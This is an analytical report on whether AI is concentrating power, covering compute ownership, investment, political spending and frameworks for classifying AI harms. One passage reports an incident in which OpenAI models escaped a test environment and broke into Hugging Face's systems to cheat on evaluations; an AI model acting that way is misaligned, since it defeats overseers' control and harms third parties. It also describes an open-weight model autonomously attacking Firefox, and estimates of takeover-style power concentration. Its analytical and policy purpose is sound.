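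The prediction about blocked gains follows from the theory of gradual disempowerment, in which pressures on the economy, culture or the state "bleed into the others" (Kulveit et al.). If a company can turn profit into political influence and influence into more profit, closing one route should make it try harder on another. Suppose it gains 10 units of influence from each of three routes, and a new law closes one. If the gains have separate causes, the company keeps 20 units. If it can redirect all its effort, it still has 30. A result of 25 would mean that half the lost gain had moved to the other routes.

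The other two predictions could also come true in an ordinary boom. When technology shares rise, the same companies can gain in many fields at once, even if nobody else has fewer options than before. But a boom would not explain why a company gains more in politics because a town has refused it a building permit.

### Who owns and who uses the computers

AI developers train and run their models on large numbers of specialized chips, whose combined capacity they call compute. The research organization Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Everyone else's combined share fell, but their capacity almost certainly grew because the total grew so quickly.

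There is no reliable trend from before generative AI to compare this increase with. Epoch AI's records begin in 2022, cover that year poorly, and include Google's own chips only from 2023. Demand for these chips comes from AI more or less by definition, but their ownership may have become concentrated for reasons not specific to AI. The hyperscalers entered the boom with more money and data centres than almost anyone else, and might have led in any technology that needed both.

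The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. An owner's power over a company that rents from it depends on whether that company could switch suppliers. Both companies have more than one supplier, and SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. However, Google also competes with Anthropic, so a conflict between them could give Google a reason to use whatever power it has as a supplier.

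Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.62 million. Among these five, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of concentration would be about 2,220, compared with 2,000 if their shares were equal, so no developer was close to dominating the rest. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI.

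Epoch AI found that most AI compute probably does not go to these leading laboratories. But OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole and could have a much larger share within a few years.

Recent sales by Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, are less concentrated than ownership of the existing stock. *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion in data-centre equipment that Nvidia sold in its latest quarter. The other 44% went to AI developers and to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. This does not contradict the 71%, because Nvidia's sales leave out the chips that Google designs for itself, which provide about three quarters of Google's compute.

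The imbalance between countries is larger. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Data centres in the United States are subject to US law, so the US government may have more potential power over the world's AI compute than any of the companies that own it.

### Investment, revenue and wages

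American investment has the clearest baseline. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, calculates that businesses' spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings equalled 2.5% of US economic output in the third quarter of 2026. From 2009 to 2024 the share was stable and averaged 1.3%. Most of the increase came after the end of 2024. AI is the obvious cause, since investment in software kept growing at its old pace, but the figures also include computers that have nothing to do with AI. AI could therefore explain extra investment of at most about 1.2% of output.

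Epoch AI forecast that hyperscalers worldwide would invest $155.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and they invested $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). If the trend continues, they would spend $770 billion over the year. But investment is only a resource and doesn't guarantee power. A company that borrows heavily to build data centres could become weaker if customers don't come.

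*Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports, using data from Synergy Research Group, that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of worldwide cloud revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Total quarterly spending had grown from about $100 billion to $143 billion in a year, partly because of AI. But the three companies already led this market before ChatGPT, and growth in a market does not in itself change each company's share. To attribute part of the 67% to AI, an analyst would have to show that the three would have lost customers to smaller rivals without it.

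The ranking of AI developers by revenue has changed quickly. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for that quarter at $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) puts OpenAI's at $10 billion, almost three times its level a year earlier. OpenAI's quarterly revenue therefore went from more than twice Anthropic's to much less than Anthropic's within a year. The figures exaggerate the reversal somewhat, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full and OpenAI does not. Even so, a company that can lose its lead within a year has less secure power than its size suggests.

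*Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026) repeats a comparison by the financier Steven Rattner between the wealth of Anthropic's founders and employees and that of the poorest third of American households. At the end of Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November 2026, about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, or about $82 million per person. The poorest third of households, some 45 million families, had a combined net worth of $432 billion, or $9,600 per family. The comparison depends on one day's share price. At the $83 a share that investors had paid the night before, the same stakes would have been worth about $370 billion.

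Almost all of this wealth comes from AI, but wealth gives its owners power only if they can use it to influence other people or limit their options. Wealth and income are also still widely spread by some measures. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that AI could change this, but notes that global income inequality is falling and that no company earns even 1% of the world's output.

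Most people's economic power depends on their wages and on being hard to replace. If labour's share of American output fell from its long-standing level of about 60% to 57%, workers would receive 5% less from the same output. Researchers could attribute such a fall to AI only if it were larger in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Suppose employment fell by 6% in those occupations and by 4% in others that faced the same interest rates and weak demand. Only the difference of two percentage points could be due to AI, and even that might have another cause, such as earlier overhiring by software companies. Data on chip purchases can't replace this comparison, because companies can buy a lot of equipment before it replaces any workers.

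### Political money and political control

In August 2025, technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), to discourage regulation of AI. It started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The committee did not exist before generative AI, so there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The money was clearly meant to affect AI policy, but donations measure an attempt to gain influence, and this attempt went badly. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the committee received no new donations between July and September 2026, while committees that favour AI safety became a major source of funds.

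The industry could easily have paid for many more committees like Leading the Future. The hyperscalers invest $770 billion a year, so they match the committee's initial $100 million in little more than an hour. The industry did not fund more, either because it expected little return or because it had other ways to influence policy.

Another way was direct access to the president. On 29 September 2026, executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House, which Donald Trump also signed. In the critical essay *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Görgen (2026) objects that the document leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose penalties. On this reading, the companies obtained official approval for regulating themselves. However, the commitment took no existing power away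 from the government, and a later president or Congress could ignore it.

In November, the Democrats won the midterm elections. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that the public dislikes unchecked AI but did not vote on AI alone. It also reports that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group, include executives at the investment firm of David Sacks, a Trump adviser. Such ties give a few people access to both money and government, but they do not show who influences whom.

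Governments can also gain power from AI at the expense of companies. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders* (2026), the political scientist José Kaire describes this in China, where Xi Jinping has placed oversight of the AI sector under a close ally, promoted companies that follow the leadership's priorities and disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. Kaire suggests that the new technology elite could become a base of support for Xi against older parts of the ruling party, but says nobody yet knows how far this goes.

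The wider decline of democracy is hard to attribute to AI. Kaire cites the V-Dem Project, which measures democracy around the world and reported in 2026 that 41% of people live in countries becoming more authoritarian. By its measure, democracy has fallen back to its 1978 level. But Kaire traces much of the repression to economic liberalization, which can frighten a dictator's allies into demanding a crackdown on possible rivals. This happened in Mexico, for example, and AI played no part in it.

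AI surveillance could make such repression cheaper, but a count of governments that use it would not show how much the technology had changed repression. A government that buys face recognition may have been arresting its critics for years. The link between surveillance and self-censorship that Kasirzadeh cites has the same problem. Researchers would learn more by comparing protests and arrests in cities that installed the same system at different times.

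### Rival models, local voters and regulators

Power over AI would be much more concentrated if only a few companies had capable models. Since January 2026, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by about four months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The average gap was about as large as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. A customer who has a dispute with a leading AI company can therefore switch to a slightly less capable model. But large models need a lot of hardware, which the customer may have to rent from a hyperscaler. Open-weight models therefore reduce the power of the companies that make the best models more than that of the companies that own the chips.

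Open-weight models also give new power to people who would misuse it. In a controlled test, Epoch AI's researchers used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, to attack six recent versions of Firefox. The model found ways in by working backwards from published software fixes, which not every user installs right away. Bogaart and colleagues report that each attack cost about $1,000 and needed no human input. If criminals can do the same, power is spreading rather than concentrating, and people are still worse off.

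Local voters have shown they can stop some of the construction that hyperscalers depend on. On 3 November 2026, they sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites a count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Voters did not need to combine these familiar, separate concerns into a theory of power to restrain some of the largest companies in the world.

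Regulators have made demands too. Hashim and Irwin report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, modeling their suit on a consumer-protection case against Meta. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports a federal investigation into possible violations of consumer-protection law. These actions show that these companies are still subject to ordinary law despite their wealth. They don't prove that regulators can control the companies, since a lawsuit can fail and a subpoena only obtains information.

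### Heads of government or slow institutions

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post from the research organization Forethought, considers heads of government more dangerous than technology executives, whom many people worried about concentrated power think of first. It estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people who control them intend. If there is a 50% chance that both conditions are met, the chance from the routes the post considers is about 11.5%. Surveyed experts gave an 18% chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization by 2030, but that estimate covers a shorter period and a much broader kind of harm, so it is not comparable with the post's.

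Heads of government are involved in most of the 23%. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI. In the other, the head of a democratic government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total. Their share is limited mainly because the company's own government would probably notice its growing power and could act against it.

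The author says that the ranges are wide and that the numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model, whose inputs are also gut estimates. The total is therefore no more reliable than those guesses. Current evidence on the routes is mixed. China has only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, so it would have a long way to go to overtake the democracies, though that count excludes smuggled chips. The White House commitment could be an early sign of an alliance between a president and AI companies, but there has also been open conflict between companies and the government. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War "a warning shot" for the dangers of concentrated power. Such a dispute can also show that companies and governments do not always act as one group.

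If Forethought's post is right, an official could detect a good deal using a dedicated category for power. The main routes to power in the post involve a small number of powerful people. The official could watch for specific signs, such as a president gaining personal control over a company's most capable systems, without combining findings on bias, misinformation and wages. But the official would still have to know whether soldiers and civil servants could refuse an unlawful order, or whether AI had already replaced them, and a defence or labour ministry might hold that information.

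The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect a slower change, with no single group in charge of it. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) describes AI as a transformative technology whose capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect people and organizations to set the pace of its effects, because they have to change how they work before they can use it well. The paper develops an argument from Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, which calls even technologies as transformative as electricity and the internet "normal".

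Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Some enthusiasts ignore this obstacle, while defenders of the existing system treat it as the end of the discussion. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether trials could become faster without becoming less safe. They see institutions as a source of stability that also needs serious reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

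On this view, each field has its own obstacles, so the effects of AI should arrive at different times. Hospitals wait for trials, and some places prohibit AI from giving legal advice. Specialists who know those obstacles would then be more useful than a general theory of power. The uneven timing would also make it harder to test whether gains move together. If one process reached finance in two years and medicine in ten, the causes would look separate in the first few years of data. Supporters of a shared shift can fairly point this out only if they state the expected delays in advance.

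Obstacles in hospitals and courts do not slow everything. American investment in computers and data centres roughly doubled as a share of the economy in less than two years. Irwin and colleagues also report an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled in a year, largely because AI sped up the company's own work. A small group that gained power through an army or an AI laboratory might not need to wait for society to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously but see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capable models to remain widely available, which would make a monopoly harder to keep.

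### How the predictions fare

The prediction that the same actors gain in several fields fits the computing industry best, but even there it fits only one company well.

| Company | Position in AI compute | Share of cloud revenue, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Largest owner | Up three percentage points in a year |
| Amazon | One of the five largest owners | Down three points in a year |
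| Microsoft | One of the five largest owners | Down in a year |
| Anthropic | Rents nearly all it uses | In the top ten for the first time |
| SpaceX | Owns data centres and rents out some capacity | In the top ten for the first time |

The cloud figures come from *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026). Google holds about 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and has one of the leading laboratories. It also credits AI with some of the recent growth in its advertising business, so its gains extend beyond the AI market. But chance would fairly often produce a single company that wins in several fields, as the example of the five large companies showed. Amazon lost cloud share despite owning a great deal of compute, and two newcomers entered the market.

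Outside computing, there is even less overlap among those gaining power. Brockman helped to fund a political committee that soon stopped attracting donations, and eight states sued OpenAI. China's leader appears to be gaining power over AI companies. The evidence that a few actors are gaining power in neighbouring markets is stronger than the evidence that the same people are gaining it across the economy, politics and surveillance.

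Ownership of compute and investment in data centres have risen together, but this is weak evidence of a single shift because buying chips is a large part of that investment. It is more useful to compare economic gains with political ones, and these diverged in 2026. The hyperscalers kept increasing their investment while the industry's main political committee lost support and voters rejected data centres. Both trends could still have a common cause, since rapid construction may have provoked the voters. In that case the growth would be limiting itself, which is nearly the opposite of the self-reinforcing shift that critics describe. A few quarters are too short a period to settle the matter.

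No clear case yet supports the prediction that blocked gains move elsewhere. The best candidate is in politics, where the industry's super PAC received no donations in the quarter when executives obtained their agreement with the White House. This looks like a switch from elections to direct access, but different people may have made the two decisions, and nobody has shown that the first led to the second. Another candidate is Nvidia's sales. Tunguz reports that Nvidia tightened its financing for neoclouds and other smaller customers, and that their share of its data-centre sales then fell from 45.3% to 44.1%. A change of about one percentage point could easily be ordinary variation, and if the financing did cause it, the gain went to different companies, the hyperscalers.

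The votes against data centres offer a better test. According to Irwin and colleagues, technology shares fell after the midterms because investors feared that Democratic victories would slow construction. Investors would have had less reason to worry if companies could build elsewhere at no extra cost. Within a few years, planning records and electricity contracts should show whether the companies that lost local votes built the same capacity elsewhere. If they did, that would show only that the votes had failed to stop construction. The prediction would pass the test if the same companies responded to the votes by gaining influence elsewhere, for instance by persuading state legislatures to take the decision away from towns.

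## Separate categories, one frame, or checks across categories

Governments and companies have to organize their work on AI harms now and can't wait years for data that might settle whether AI is causing a single shift in power. They could keep separate categories, describe every harm within one frame such as power or human rights, or keep the categories and add a procedure for checking across them.

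### What separate categories do well

An agency has only the powers that a legislature gave it. If no law forbids companies from weakening their workers' bargaining position, a privacy regulator that fined a company for doing so would probably lose in court, however good its evidence. Narrow remits also protect the people an agency regulates, because they can read the rules beforehand and appeal if officials go beyond them. A regulator with a general duty to prevent harmful shifts in power could investigate almost anyone, and would itself be a new concentration of power.

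The work also calls for different skills. An engineer testing whether a model leaks its training data needs different methods and records from a statistician testing whether a hiring tool rejects older applicants. If both use standard headings, others can compare their results with earlier ones. Previtali and Furtado, in *Naming the unseen*, a commentary for privacy professionals, complain that inconsistent categories already make it hard to compare risks or decide which to deal with first. Replacing the headings with one broad theme would make comparison harder still.

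Victims need a definite wrong to complain about, and courts can be strict about what counts. *Against Privacy Essentialism* (Solove, 2026) discusses TransUnion, an American credit agency that wrongly flagged thousands of customers as possible terrorists or other serious criminals. In 2021, the Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue for damages because TransUnion had sent the misleading reports to other businesses. It did not let another 6,332 sue, because their reports had never left the company. Solove considers this view of harm much too narrow. But while courts hold it, someone who claimed to have lost a small share of a whole society's influence would have almost no chance of success.

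Narrow categories can also produce improvements that anyone can check. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed people's gender from photographs, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Microsoft's system made no mistakes about lighter-skinned men but misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies.

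| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies from the first audit improved a great deal, and Kairos and Amazon, which that audit did not cover, did worse than any of them. The comparison is rough, because nobody knows how Kairos and Amazon would have scored earlier, and the other three might have improved without the publicity. It is still good evidence that publishing a specific, embarrassing number can lead a company to fix a specific fault.

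Buolamwini and Gebru measured only bias, but they avoided the mistake that Crenshaw found in the General Motors case by examining gender and skin type together. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, so an auditor who looked at gender and skin type separately would have missed how much higher the rate was for darker-skinned women.

Closing the gap, like equalizing the errors in COMPAS, didn't settle whether anyone should use the system. In 2022, Microsoft announced that it would stop offering gender guesses.

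Separate categories work best when someone can identify the victims and prove the cause. In *The Developing Law of AI*, Kaminski points out that AI harms tend to be systemic, to occur at scale and to raise difficult questions of causation, and that some are only risks of future harm. These features make lawsuits a poor remedy and favour rules that apply before harm occurs, although Kaminski warns that such regulation has known problems.

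### Solove's sixteen privacy problems

Solove's work on privacy shows how to divide a large subject while keeping its parts connected. Earlier scholars had looked for one feature that every privacy problem shares. Solove thought their definitions either left out serious problems or covered nearly everything. He borrowed an idea from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who observed that games share no single feature but resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family.

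The resulting taxonomy has 16 problems in four groups: information collection, information processing, information dissemination, and invasions into people's lives. The groups roughly follow information from the moment someone collects it. Each problem can have its own remedy, but people who work on one can borrow tools used on another.

Two of Solove's 16 privacy problems are especially relevant to the claim that separate categories can hide structural change. One is surveillance, which he says discourages people from lawful speech, reading and association, and gives too much power to those who watch. A privacy officer who used this description in the hypothetical warehouse would have had to ask what monitoring enabled managers to do, as well as how long they kept the data. An existing category can therefore cover power.

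Aggregation is the harm that arises when someone combines pieces of information that reveal little on their own. In 1983, the US Supreme Court saw no privacy problem in police tracking a car on public roads. By 2018, it had come to accept that a collection of information can be harmful even when no single piece of it is, and it ruled that people can reasonably expect privacy in a long record of their movements, which can reveal their family life, politics and religion.

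Solove also warns against silos. Data security split from privacy as a field in the early 2000s, and he thinks the protection of personal data suffered as a result. His argument for flexible categories therefore doesn't support keeping an organization's specialists apart.

*Distinguishing Privacy Law* (Angel and Calo, 2024) argues that Solove's approach has no principled limit. Privacy scholars now also study consumer manipulation and algorithmic bias, and a field that includes anything resembling its existing subjects can keep growing. This resembles the objection that power explains too much. Angel and Calo also worry that a sceptical judge could take discrimination less seriously if it were relabelled as a privacy problem. Solove answers that narrow definitions have done more damage, as when courts ignored a harm because nobody had disclosed a secret.

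Either danger could be greater, depending on which laws apply. A victim gains little by calling a harm a breach of privacy if discrimination law already offers strong remedies for it, but a broad idea of privacy may be the only protection available when no other law applies. An AI assessor could follow a harm across several headings and still let the victim's lawyer choose the heading with the best remedy.

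### More than one heading for the same risk

The easiest check across categories is to let coders file an entry under every heading where it belongs. Suppose a collection has 1,000 entries, and coders who may choose only one heading put 40 of them under power. If another 110 entries discuss power as a secondary theme, allowing several headings raises its share from 4% to 15%. Researchers can also count how many of those 150 entries mention surveillance or jobs. These counts show which harms authors connect, but they can't show that one harm causes another.

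However, multiple coding is less reliable. With 24 subdomains, a coder makes 24 yes-or-no decisions about each entry. If two coders agree on each decision 90% of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all 24 for only about 8% of entries (0.9²⁴). Even if they agree on each decision 98% of the time, they will agree on all 24 for only about 62% of entries. The percentages for different headings also add up to more than 100%, which can confuse readers.

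A sensible compromise is to give each entry one main heading and a few secondary ones. Totals would count each entry once, under its main heading, and anyone studying power could search both kinds of heading. This would help users of a database such as the MIT Repository, but not agencies that don't share their evidence.

### A separate tier for harm to society

Another option is to keep the existing headings and add a level for society as a whole. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm. If police use a biased face recognition system, a person it misidentifies suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these harms across the affected group. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that everyone in society shares, including people the system never scanned. Here, that interest is living in a society that treats people equally.

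Suppose a city's AI system overcharges 200,000 residents by €5 each, and officials can't explain how it calculated the bills. Hardly anyone would go to court over €5. A group lawsuit could recover the collective loss of €1 million, but officials would still be making decisions they couldn't explain or justify, which also affects residents who were billed correctly.

Smuha gives three reasons why individual complaints may not address such harms. People may not know that a system has harmed them, or the harm to each of them may be too small to justify the cost of a lawsuit. They may also have consented to something that mainly affects others, as when a company uses one person's data to target someone else.

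Environmental law faced similar problems, and Smuha suggests borrowing its solutions. Developers would assess the effects of certain AI systems in advance and let the public comment. A public agency would monitor how AI affects society, much as the European Environment Agency monitors air and water. Anyone could ask public authorities for information about their AI systems and challenge an unlawful decision without proving a personal loss.

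These measures would give somebody the job of looking for changes that no individual complaint would reveal, which the categories alone don't do. Interests such as the rule of law are hard to measure, so Smuha proposes breaking them into elements that people can assess, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. A new agency could also become one more silo if other regulators stopped thinking about society.

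The tier would not necessarily cover every shift in power either. Smuha defines harm as a "wrongful" setback to an interest, and a company that wins its market lawfully may have wronged nobody. The people in charge of the tier would have to decide whether the label "societal" covers such lawful changes.

### Adding up small effects

Cumulative effects assessment is meant to prevent many acceptable decisions from adding up to an unacceptable result. An analyst chooses something worth protecting, such as a river, then lists the past, current and foreseeable projects that affect it and estimates their combined effect. Suppose a river can absorb 100 kilograms of a pollutant a day, and 12 factories each apply to discharge 10. An official who considered each application separately would see a factory using only a tenth of the river's capacity, but the 12 factories together would exceed that capacity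 by 20%.

In the invented city with one main supplier of workplace software, officials could choose to protect workers' ability to find an employer that doesn't use the same system. Each time a large employer signed a contract with the supplier, officials would add its jobs to the total the software already covered. The total would reveal a change that no single contract shows. But officials would need information about every other contract, and they would have to decide how much coverage is too much, with no established limit to guide them. The method can also seem unfair, since the eleventh factory may be refused even though it pollutes no more than the first.

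The United States has used this method for decades but recently weakened it. From the late 1970s until 2025, except for a break between 2020 and 2022, federal regulations required agencies to consider a project's effects together with those of other projects, whoever carried them out. In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, announced that it was withdrawing all its regulations on environmental reviews, including this one. It told agencies to keep considering reasonably foreseeable effects, whether or not they are classed as cumulative. Agencies can still examine combined effects, but they have more freedom to decide how broadly to do so.

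The Supreme Court narrowed reviews further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote part of Utah. An appeal court faulted the board for not looking closely enough at the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court ruled that an agency need not study the effects of separate projects that it has no authority to regulate.

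This makes an agency's remit the limit of what it has to assess. If the same principle applied to AI, a privacy regulator could approve a monitoring system without considering its effect on strikes, because another agency deals with labour. But the judges had practical reasons. The review of the railway already ran to more than 3,600 pages, and long reviews give opponents more chances to delay a project. Requiring agencies to consider combined effects also doesn't guarantee that they will do it well. Ronald Burris and Larry Canter called their 1997 study of American practice *Cumulative impacts are not properly addressed in environmental assessments*.

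### What very large platforms have to report

The EU's Digital Services Act already requires some companies to look at several kinds of social harm together. It applies this duty to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, they must assess four groups of systemic risk:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, including privacy, free expression and media pluralism;
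- harm to public debate, elections and public security;
- harm related to gender-based violence, public health, children, and physical and mental well-being.

They must also consider how five features of their services influence these risks: recommendation and other algorithms, content moderation, terms of use, advertising systems and data practices. If a company finds that its recommendation algorithm contributes to all four groups of risk, it has found a common cause that separate reports on elections and children might have missed. The company must reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish the results. Fines for breaking the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

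The companies published their first reports in November 2024. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups coordinated by the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe released an initial analysis. The coalition found that the reports focused on what users post and contained too little about how the platforms' own design creates risk. It also found little data on whether the companies' countermeasures worked and little sign of serious consultation with affected people. The groups campaign for stronger regulation, so they probably expected more than the companies did. But the missing data is a problem for any reader, because nobody outside a company can check its conclusions without it.

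In *Collective Societal Risks*, an analysis for the Swedish trade agency Kommerskollegium, Lund argues that EU rules focus on technical risks, illegal content and individual harm, and overlook the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems on society. The text of the Digital Services Act is broader, since its duties on elections and public debate apply even when nothing illegal has happened. The first reports still give Lund's criticism some support, because companies that focus on individual posts will tend to miss effects that build up through lawful design.

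The Act also has each company assess its own services. Five platforms could each conclude that they had little effect on local newspapers, even if together they had taken most of the newspapers' readers. The Act doesn't list concentration of power as a risk or expressly require companies to consider whether one risk makes another worse, so a company could assess all 20 combinations without considering either.

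### Human rights as a common frame

In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) propose starting risk taxonomies with people and their rights instead of the AI model. They argue that taxonomies reflect the purposes and incentives of the institutions that build them. Companies use their frameworks for purposes such as meeting regulations and setting priorities, and the frameworks' vocabulary of "mitigations" and "safeguards" favours technical solutions over accountability and remedies for victims.

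Domino and Weedon's main example is a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment. The models then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to cheat on their evaluations. News reports described a "rogue" agent, but Domino and Weedon point out that several human design decisions contributed to the incident. An independent investigation described some of these decisions but treated the company's governance as outside its scope. The choice of category thus affected which questions the investigators pursued, although nobody had concealed the decisions.

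A human rights assessment identifies whose rights a system affects, who is responsible and how victims can obtain a remedy. It can cover most of the usual harm categories. The New Zealand Human Rights Commission's *AI and Digital Technologies* applies it to privacy, discrimination, exclusion from digital services, lost jobs, the misuse of Māori data and environmental damage. Companies can rank such different harms by severity using the UN's principles on business and human rights, under which severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it would be to put right. Like impact materiality, this counts harm to people outside the company.

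This approach would have handled the diverted strike better than any of the five specialists did. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects trade unions and the right to strike, so an assessor would have to ask whether software that reroutes orders makes strikes useless. But the United States has never ratified the treaty, so American workers could not rely on it.

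Remedies are a weak point even where countries recognize the rights. Chatham House, a British research institute, notes that existing law covers some wrongs by AI systems, but finds no clear route to a remedy for people whose human rights those systems violate. Smuha adds that courts usually require proof of individual harm, so human rights law may not help when everyone loses a little influence. A government's growing dependence on three suppliers might not violate anybody's rights. Rights can also conflict, as when one person's free expression invades another's privacy, and the human rights frame does not settle which should prevail.

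### A matrix of effects

A matrix is the most direct way to look for connections between harms. An analyst writes the same list of harms down the side and across the top. In each cell, the analyst records whether an increase in the harm on the left would worsen or lessen the harm at the top, along with the mechanism and the evidence. In the 1960s, Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed a version of this method, called cross-impact analysis, for forecasting.

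The work grows quickly with the number of harms, because n harms have n × (n − 1) possible effects on one another. The seven MIT domains give 42 cells and the 24 subdomains give 552. A panel that spent half an hour on each cell would need 21 hours for the domains and 276 for the subdomains. Some cells would have good evidence. The GDPR study, for example, could inform a cell on how privacy rules affect market concentration. Many others would contain guesses, and adding up their numerical scores would make the result look more precise than it is.

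A matrix of pairs also misses effects that occur only when three harms are present together, so it is better for organizing discussion of a few closely connected harms than for calculating total risk from AI.

### The 2026 proposals to slow down AI

The debate over slowing the development of the most advanced AI suits a small matrix, because a measure that improves safety could weaken competition or concentrate power. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies and governments limit the pace of progress (Amodei, 2026). He gives two main reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that more capable systems with similar faults could cause a catastrophe.

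Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind expressed support the same day.

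Six days later, four paying AI subscribers sued the four companies. They argue that the companies agreed on progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", which makes the subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself or asking Congress for regulation.

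*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved the emphasis to legislation. It proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, and government power to block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

The matrix below covers three harms that people on different sides of this debate want to avoid.

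| If this increases | Effect on unsafe AI | Effect on weak competition | Effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe AI | – | An accident could lead to rules that only large companies can afford to follow | Governments could take emergency control of leading systems |
| Weak competition | Companies have less reason to rush, but also less reason to compete on safety | – | Customers and governments have fewer suppliers to choose from |
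| Concentrated power | Fewer people can stop a reckless decision, but fewer have to agree to be careful | Leading companies can influence rules to keep rivals out | – |

Amodei and the plaintiffs disagree most sharply about how weaker competition affects safety. Amodei thinks commercial competition can cause a "race to the bottom". The plaintiffs' lead lawyer says AI could escape human control if profit-seeking companies manage safety through private agreements. Each side could be right about a different kind of agreement. An agreement to delay risky training might reduce the pressure to rush, while an agreement not to criticize competitors' safety records would remove a reason to be careful.

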